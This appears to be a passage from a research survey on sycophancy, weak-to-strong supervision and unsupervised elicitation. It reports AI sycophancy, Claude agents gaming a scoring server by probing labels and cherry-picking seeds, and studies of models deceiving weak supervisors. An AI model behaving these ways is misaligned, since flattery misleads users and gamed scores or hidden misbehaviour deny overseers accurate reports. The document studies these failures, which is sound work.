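| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.22 | 76% |

The judge's preference is the same in every row. A weaker preference can lead to the same result if optimisation is stronger. If the judge prefers the false answer only 55% of the time, the share still reaches 76% at β = 10.

In general, the share of agreeing answers changes by

p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the base model's shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) within each group. Sycophancy grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this just means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

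When β is large, a few very high rewards can make training increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers have −0.5 and the tenth has 2. The agreeing answers average −0.25, and at β = 0.5 their share falls from 30% to 29%. At β = 2, it rises from 30% to 71%, though a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

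The factor p₁p₀ is small when the base model nearly always gives the true answer, so such a model is safer. If the false answer in the first example had started at 1% instead of 30%, β = 4 would have raised it only to 7%, although that still makes false answers about seven times as common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced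 it on the others, so optimisation isn't harmful in itself.

### A penalty that cancels the bias

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing. Whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, the developer subtracts from its reward

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

In the first example, λ is 0.5 at every β, so the two answers have equal rewards and the share of false answers stays at 30%. The correction doesn't push the share any lower because it is meant only to keep the trained model no worse than the base model, while preserving as much as possible of what training achieved.

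Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which of users' beliefs are false. A developer who had that knowledge for every prompt would have little need to trust the judge. The researchers didn't test their correction. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy, but they warn that training may exploit the detector's errors.

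### Sycophancy in human and model preferences

Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that optimising answers against a preference model could increase several forms of sycophancy.

Later measurements suggest that the human preference for agreement is weak and often justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points in that dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members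 of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

Agreement is fine when the user is right, and people often preferred it most in those cases. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

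Shapira and colleagues argue for feedback from explicit rules or from models because the bias comes from humans. That would help only if model judges were free of the bias, and sometimes they aren't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

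They then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, once with instructions that emphasised each value and once with instructions that emphasised its opposite. The table shows how much more often the first set of models agreed with users when they shouldn't have:

| Training steps | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end, the difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. This fits the theory, but the effect is modest. Models trained with the value-emphasising instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect. With 20 random values, some differences were positive and others negative.

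Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from different stages of training. Models with no post-training already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", they mostly kept their answers, whereas every post-trained model changed its answers more often than its base model did. In Tülu 3, these changes were worst after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced them.

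### A constitution that discouraged sycophancy

A judge may reward sycophancy even when told not to. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, into 329 grading items. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of answers on the 89 items most relevant to the experiments, and also ranked the answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then built a reward from a weighted sum of the item scores, choosing the weights to predict the rankings.

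Praise in an answer may be sincere, so the grader couldn't score sycophancy from the text alone. It removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new answer and checked whether the new answer's judgment differed from the original's.

Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning that if two answers scored the same on everything else, the more sycophantic one earned the higher reward. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative, so the same constitution created different incentives depending on which model applied it.

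This incentive would have been hard to see in an ordinary reward model, but here it was a single number, which Gaebler and colleagues replaced with a penalty. They then fine-tuned the models on the answer to each training prompt that scored highest under the new reward. To test the result, they asked each model to rate the same text from one to five, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. A model that ignored the user's opinion would give the same average rating both times.

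Stronger penalties reduced the difference substantially in all three models. Training used poems and maths solutions, but the difference also shrank for written arguments, which the models hadn't trained on. With the strongest penalties, it was smaller than in any of the comparison models, though it didn't disappear. One reason is that the grader sometimes gives a sycophantic answer too low a sycophancy score, and that answer can still win however large the penalty is. The experiment selected from a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't show whether a model under continued reinforcement learning would find ways around the grader.

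### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the same problem in a released product, with users as the judges. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

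The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and didn't publish the effect of each change separately.

The model did well on the standard tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. The trial was a poor check because it relied on users' approval, which the new reward also measured.

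But users don't always want more agreement. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people rated a chatbot told to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version.

### Whether stronger models are less sycophantic

Early studies often found that larger models were more sycophantic. Measurements from 2026 are more encouraging for factual questions, but not for advice.

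De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions they could answer. Among models trained to follow instructions, larger ones gave up the right answer less often under pressure. This was mainly because they started with a stronger preference for the right answer, and only partly because the same pressure moved them less. From the smallest to the largest instruction-trained model in a family, the initial preference grew by a median of 7.7 units of log-probability, while the shift under pressure shrank by only 1.4.

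*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy on medical questions declined clearly with size in Qwen 3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and more weakly in Llama 3. But *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that, among six models, the more capable ones were better at resisting sycophancy. OpenAI's o3 gave in 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1.

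Conlon and Schwardmann studied advice by sending 60 messages about decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including several models released in 2026. In each message, the user said which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. In three models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning made little difference. Many of these decisions had no correct answer, so a model could side with the user without saying anything false.

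Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement. All 14 agreed inappropriately more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Why knowing the truth isn't enough

A judge's verdict depends on what it knows and on how much it values each quality in an answer. Suppose a judge gives an answer a points for being true and b points for agreeing with the user, and assigns probability q to the answer that really is true. The other answer is false but agrees with the user, and its expected lead is

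b − a(2q − 1)

If a = 1 and b = 1.5, a judge that gives both answers an equal chance of being true (q = 0.5) scores the false answer 1.5 points higher. A judge that is certain of the truth (q = 1) still scores the false answer 0.5 points higher, which is the reward gap in the first example. Greater knowledge removes the bias only if the judge gives truth more weight than agreement. With b = 0.6, a judge scores the true answer higher if it gives that answer a probability above 0.8. This may be why stronger models do better on factual questions but not on advice, where there is often no fact to know.

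Real reward models can also score the right answer higher at first, then favour a wrong one when the user suggests it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer higher, then added a user's wrong suggestion. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters switched to the wrong answer 34.6% of the time, and an 8B model from the same series did so 21.9% of the time. Another 8B model switched 50% of the time. Attempts to remove the agreement signal from the models' activations cut one model's rate on another test from 36.5% to 16.0%, but raised a different model's rate on maths from 75.6% to 88.7%.

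*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found something similar in model judges. Fifteen judges each chose the better of two answers. When Wu then calmly told them they had chosen the other one, nine almost always noticed. When Wu reported their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median judge gave way 91.4% of the time. The judges could see what they had chosen, so forgetting doesn't explain the reversals. However, the pairs had no verified right answer, and the pressure came from the experimenter, not from a user in the conversation being graded.

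An ordinary accuracy test may miss a bias like this. When Wu randomly swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, the accuracy of the reward model trained on it dropped by only 0.9 points. A more direct test would have the judge grade the same answers twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions in the two prompts, much as Gaebler and colleagues did with their ratings.

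## Weak-to-strong training: when the student overrules its supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker model (the supervisor). Burns and colleagues designed the set-up as a stand-in for people supervising models that know more than they do. A student that copied every label would be no better than its supervisor, so the method is useful only if the student departs from the labels where they are wrong. Their most successful way of encouraging this assumes that the stronger model is right, because it rewards the student for keeping its own answer without checking whether that answer is correct.

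### Measuring what the student recovers

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This is the supervisor. Have it label a new set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with correct labels.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

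PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

One test used AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the supervisor. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of photographs. A stronger student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, its ceiling. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling, so its PGR was 41.5%. A smaller student reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8%. A higher PGR therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

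The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, converted to yes/no questions, ordinary fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. On chess puzzles, it recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Some chess students did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. Training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess but made little or no difference elsewhere.

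Results were worst on the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The PGR there was usually about 10%. First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### A loss that backs the student's own answer

To encourage the student to disagree with bad labels, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss:

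loss = (1 − a) CE(f, w) + a CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "true" and w is the supervisor's. The student's own answer, h, is f hardened to 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when f matches its target, and a sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single combined target:

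(1 − a) w + a h

Suppose a = 0.75, the student gives "true" a probability of 0.8, and the supervisor's label is "false". Then h = 1, w = 0, and the combined target is 0.75. Training nudges the student from 0.8 towards 0.75, so it still answers "true". This would happen whether the right answer was "true" or "false", because the loss doesn't include the ground truth.

With a = 0.5 and h = 1, the target is (w + 1)/2, which is above 0.5 unless the supervisor is certain of "false". Once a reaches 0.5, the supervisor's label therefore can't outweigh the student's answer on any single example. The supervisor has most of its influence early in training, because a starts at 0 and rises to its full value over the first fifth of the run. By then, the labels have already shaped the answers that later training reinforces. The cut-off for h also matters, because it counts exactly half of each batch as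 "true". If the student gives one example a 0.6 probability of "true" but rates most of the others higher, that answer can still be recorded as "false".

Burns and colleagues set a to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also helped little, or did harm, when the supervisor and student were close in strength or on tasks where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The half-and-half cut-off is practical only when there are few possible answers and the developer knows roughly how common each one is.

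Later results are mixed too. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to supervise a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The confidence loss raised the PGR from 46% to 61% on science questions (SciQ), but lowered it from 4% to −11% on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). With the confidence loss, the student scored 62.2% on BoolQ, below its supervisor's 64.9%, although it could reach 89.9% with correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) compared the two losses on harmlessness data, using pairs of GPT-2 models that are close in strength. The confidence loss changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, and its warm-up phase needed careful tuning.

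### Why a student can beat its labels

The main explanation is that the supervisor's mistakes are hard for the student to reproduce. In the GPT-4 family, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though all of them were trained to copy its labels. The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mostly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the ground truth better than it matched the labels it was trained on.

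Burns and colleagues tested this explanation by training simple classifiers on a model's activations and changing the kind of error in the labels while keeping the error rate the same. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, but when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on it.

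A further experiment made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every prompt. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The student had learned to repeat an opinion stated in the prompt, much as a sycophantic model does. Models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so the results with model supervisors could be too optimistic about what would happen with human ones.

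The student also needs to know things that its supervisor doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a supervisor with 70% accuracy can train a student from 60% to 75%. Suppose the questions are yes/no and the errors are independent. Both models are right on 42% of the questions, only the supervisor is right on 28%, only the student is right on 18%, and both are wrong on 12%. A student that settled every disagreement correctly would score 88%. But if the student knew only things the supervisor also knew, settling every disagreement correctly would give 70%. A theoretical analysis, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), likewise finds that the gain grows as the two models become less similar.

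The confidence loss can't correct a mistake that both models share. If both are certain of the same wrong answer, the combined target is that answer for any value of a. When only the student is confidently wrong, the loss reinforces its error against the supervisor's correct label. It would reinforce a deceptive answer in the same way, because h records what the student answers, not what it believes. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes, among other things, that base models are not deceptive.

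### What unlabelled data can't settle

A developer without ground truth would like to know whether a particular student will improve on a particular supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data can't settle this in general. They study a simple student that can represent only some patterns. It inherits the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest:

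- supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part
- student's error = inherited part + A

All of these are mean squared errors, and A is the error the student would still make if trained on perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor only if the filtered part is larger than A. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ greatly in how much they help the same student.

Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same inputs and supervisor labels. Under one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 point higher than the supervisor's. Under the other, its error is 3 points lower. Comparing several supervisors doesn't remove the ambiguity, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share. A small number of correct labels can remove it. The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, which isn't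 true of a fully fine-tuned language model. But there is no obvious reason to expect the ambiguity to go away with a more complicated student.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) find that, in their theoretical model, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Label refinement, in which the strong model reads some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels itself, also leaves such an error. They assume that an aligned model differs from an unaligned one only in how often it draws on each of a set of hidden concepts. This may not hold for real models, but in their experiment on primary-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers. Refined labels worked better, but not as well as answers from a capable model.

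### Methods found by automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for better methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were given a shared forum, tools for training models and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

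Several of their methods weigh each weak label against what the strong model already leans towards. One, with a PGR of 0.78, works like this:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders, and turn its leanings into a starting probability.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of each kind. The estimate uses features such as the supervisor's confidence, how steady the student's leaning is across wordings, and whether the two agree.
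3. Combine the starting probability and the weak label by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the resulting labels, then use its new predictions to repeat the estimate. Do this twice.

For example, suppose the student gives answer A a starting probability of 0.8 and the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such examples, whichever answer is better, the probability of A falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, and the label becomes B. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the probability falls to 0.63 and the label stays A. If the supervisor is right 50% of the time, the probability stays at 0.8. This method is more careful than a fixed weight, but it has no ground truth for the supervisor's error rate and infers it partly from the student's preferences. A confidently wrong student can therefore make a good supervisor look unreliable.

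Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. If the resulting prediction agrees with the weak label, the example's weight is the higher of the two confidences; otherwise, its weight is close to zero. A third method, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the data that scores best on several measures, chiefly how well the student's internal representations predict the weak label. This should remove random errors, but it could keep systematic errors that are easy for the student to represent.

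The methods probably work less well elsewhere than the 0.97 suggests. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set. Some retrained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the team disqualified the cheating it detected.

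Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Its score on code was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths. Trusting the student more is therefore a good rule only on tasks where its predictions are already accurate.

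They also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers were more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best.) The correction did almost nothing because the base model gave A and B nearly equal probabilities when it had to choose in a single token. In the example above, a starting probability of 0.52 instead of 0.8 would fall to 0.32 after a 70% reliable supervisor chose B, while a student with no preference would end at 0.30. The team suspects that letting the model reason before it chooses would give a stronger signal, but hasn't tested this.

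### Deciding case by case whom to trust

Other methods use ground truth from one task to learn whether to trust the student or its supervisor on another. Lang and colleagues train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They collect the student's answers to ARC, a set of school science questions, and train a classifier to predict which are right. On a new task, the student trains on its own answer wherever P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

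The table gives the PGR for a 14B Qwen student with two different supervisors:

| Supervisor | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
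| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

The selective method did best every time, but it had the advantage of seeing the correct ARC answers, which the other two methods never saw. A control run, using the Qwen supervisor, included those answers in training but did not use the classifier to choose labels. It scored 64.4% on SciQ, achieving about three quarters of the selective method's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. On CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading, it scored 29.7% and achieved only about a third of the improvement, so choosing between the labels seems to matter there.

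The classifier also has to work on the new task. One measure is how often it gives a higher score to a question the student gets right than to one the student gets wrong, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on ARC reached 89% on SciQ but only 48% on primary-school maths, where it would have overruled weak labels more or less at random.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) judge the supervisor instead of the student. A small network uses the supervisor's activations at the last token of its answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The method drops doubtful examples and trains the student only on the highest-scoring labels, so the student never directly overrules the supervisor.

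Their measure of success, recovery, compares the student with its own score before training, whereas PGR compares it with the supervisor's score. The difference is large when the student starts far ahead of the supervisor. On multiple-choice questions, a 0.6B Qwen3 supervisor scored 52.6% and the untrained 14B student already scored 79.4%. The student reached 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% on trusted labels, and 87.0% on correct labels. The recovery from random labels was 87%, but their PGR would be 97%.

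On competition maths, trust filtering recovered 89 to 92% of the improvement from correct labels, compared with 73 to 85% for random selection. But in one check, only 69% of the labels it kept were correct.

In chess, the 14B student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with correct ones. Most of this advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. About 5% of the selected moves were wrong according to the puzzle collection, and replacing them with the collection's answers lowered the score only to 43.6%. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but a random selection of equally easy ones gave just 35.9%. The result didn't hold for every model family, as a 13B OLMo 2 student scored 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

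Trust functions worked when the old and new tasks shared a format, such as multiple choice, and got worse when the format changed. Both methods replace general trust in the stronger model with the narrower assumption that signs of a right answer on one task will also indicate a right answer on the next.

### Weak-to-strong deception

A student could also disagree with its supervisor in a harmful way. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen et al., 2024) defines weak-to-strong deception as a strong model behaving well in areas its supervisor knows and misbehaving in areas its supervisor doesn't know.

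Their supervisor taught the student to recognise which of two answers was harmless. They then added a goal that pulled the other way. In the explicit version, whenever the student leaned towards the harmful answer, an extra term in the loss pushed it further in that direction. In the implicit version, the student also trained on 4,000 examples that rewarded helpfulness. A model counted as knowing an item if, after training on ground truth, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. The deception score is

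DS = (new errors on items that only the strong model knows) / (all new errors)

where a new error is an item that the student got right with harmlessness as its only goal and wrong after the second goal was added.

In the first experiments, with GPT-2 and OPT models, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5. Scores rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. The pattern was similar with DPO and a related method, and with Mistral and Llama 3 models. Using an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the scores somewhat, but training only on labels that the supervisor had got right with high confidence didn't lower them.

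Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception, but random errors would also produce one. If 30% of all items were known only to the strong model, random errors would give a score of about 0.3. For one supervisor, they did compare the score with the share of such items, and found that the score grew faster as students got stronger. From this they conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive.

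A simpler explanation is that the student learns the items only the strong model knows least firmly, because the supervisor's labels for them are most often unsure or wrong. Any competing goal would then change those answers first. The paper's example, a question about stealing electricity from a utility company, fits this explanation. A strong model trained on ground truth gave the harmless answer a probability of 0.99. The student trained on weak labels had barely learned it, giving it only 0.53, and adding the helpfulness goal lowered that to 0.30. The failure of the confidence filter also fits, because the filter removes all training on items the supervisor doesn't know.

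To show deception, an experiment would need evidence that the student itself represented the right answer but gave another, or that it answered differently when the supervisor could check. This design tests for neither. Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. Students without a second goal still made errors on items that only the strong model knew, and the researchers could not separate active deception from the effect of bad labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the same phenomenon as strong models overfitting to noisy labels. The danger for the supervisor is similar either way, since the new errors fall where it is least able to notice them.

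A later test, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), drops the second goal from the definition and counts cases where the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak one is uncertain. Of the quantities it examined, the strong model's variance was most closely associated with these cases. Variance normally means how much a model's predictions change when its training data changes. This suggests unstable learning more than a strategy, though a correlation can't rule out a strategy.

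## Using a strong model's own consistency in place of labels

Weak-to-strong training starts from outside labels, even if the student model later departs from some of them. In unsupervised elicitation, the developer supplies only the questions, and the labels are whichever answers fit together best according to the model. The argument for this is that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as correct arithmetic and helpfulness, so later training only has to bring them out. This is the most extreme form of the assumption that the stronger model is right, because the model's own consistency replaces ground truth.

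### Contrast-consistent search

An early method reads answers from a model's activations and ignores what the model writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, named it contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, to remove the trace of the words themselves. A probe (a small classifier that reads activations) then gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises

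(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training has a similar purpose but a different formula.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues filled the prompt with wrong answers, one model's accuracy on direct questions fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. A model's activations can therefore contain the right answer even when its output is wrong.

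However, the loss stays the same if "true" and "false" swap places. The researchers chose the reading that scored higher on the test, which requires ground truth.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels with a high score:

U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

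The sum is the mutual predictability. For each example xᵢ, the model is given every other example with its label and assigns a probability to the label yᵢ. The sum is high when a single concept explains all the labels. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. α sets the balance between mutual predictability and this penalty.

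There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
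5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the result. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with others, using Llama 3.1 models (accuracy in %):

| Task | Correct labels | Human annotators' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
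| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better chat answer (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

The last task tests something models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five human annotators correctly identified the man's post about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80% without any labels.

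ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's existing understanding of the task. If so, the wrong labels probably match mistakes the model already makes, and fine-tuning would reinforce those mistakes.

A larger test used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers. A reward model trained on those labels was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't show that the answers were correct.

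Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A developer whose standard differs from the model's has to supply labels or describe the standard.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence

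Much simpler methods get most of the same benefit. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This alone closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so much of the gap came from the model not recognising the task. Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions back to it as examples, closed 83 to 100% of the gap when combined with a rule against contradictions.

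These results come from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels added roughly 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that scale, and they had trouble reproducing it at a smaller scale. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels climbed to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples, and a developer without ground truth wouldn't know when to stop the search.

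They also found that leaked information about the correct answers helped the TruthfulQA result. ICM's consistency rule for that dataset used the correct answers, because it gave two answers to a question the same label only if both were right or both were wrong. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers and share a label, so a model that can rule out London also labels Saint Petersburg correctly.

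Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace the useful information back to pretraining. They define coherence as the log-probability a model gives to a set of answers jointly, a measure closely related to mutual predictability. They prove a guaranteed minimum accuracy for training that uses coherence to supplement some correct labels. This minimum is highest when the model's probabilities match the process that produced the true answers as closely as possible. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, actual accuracy may be well above this minimum. The guarantee also provides little assurance where the pretraining text is wrong.

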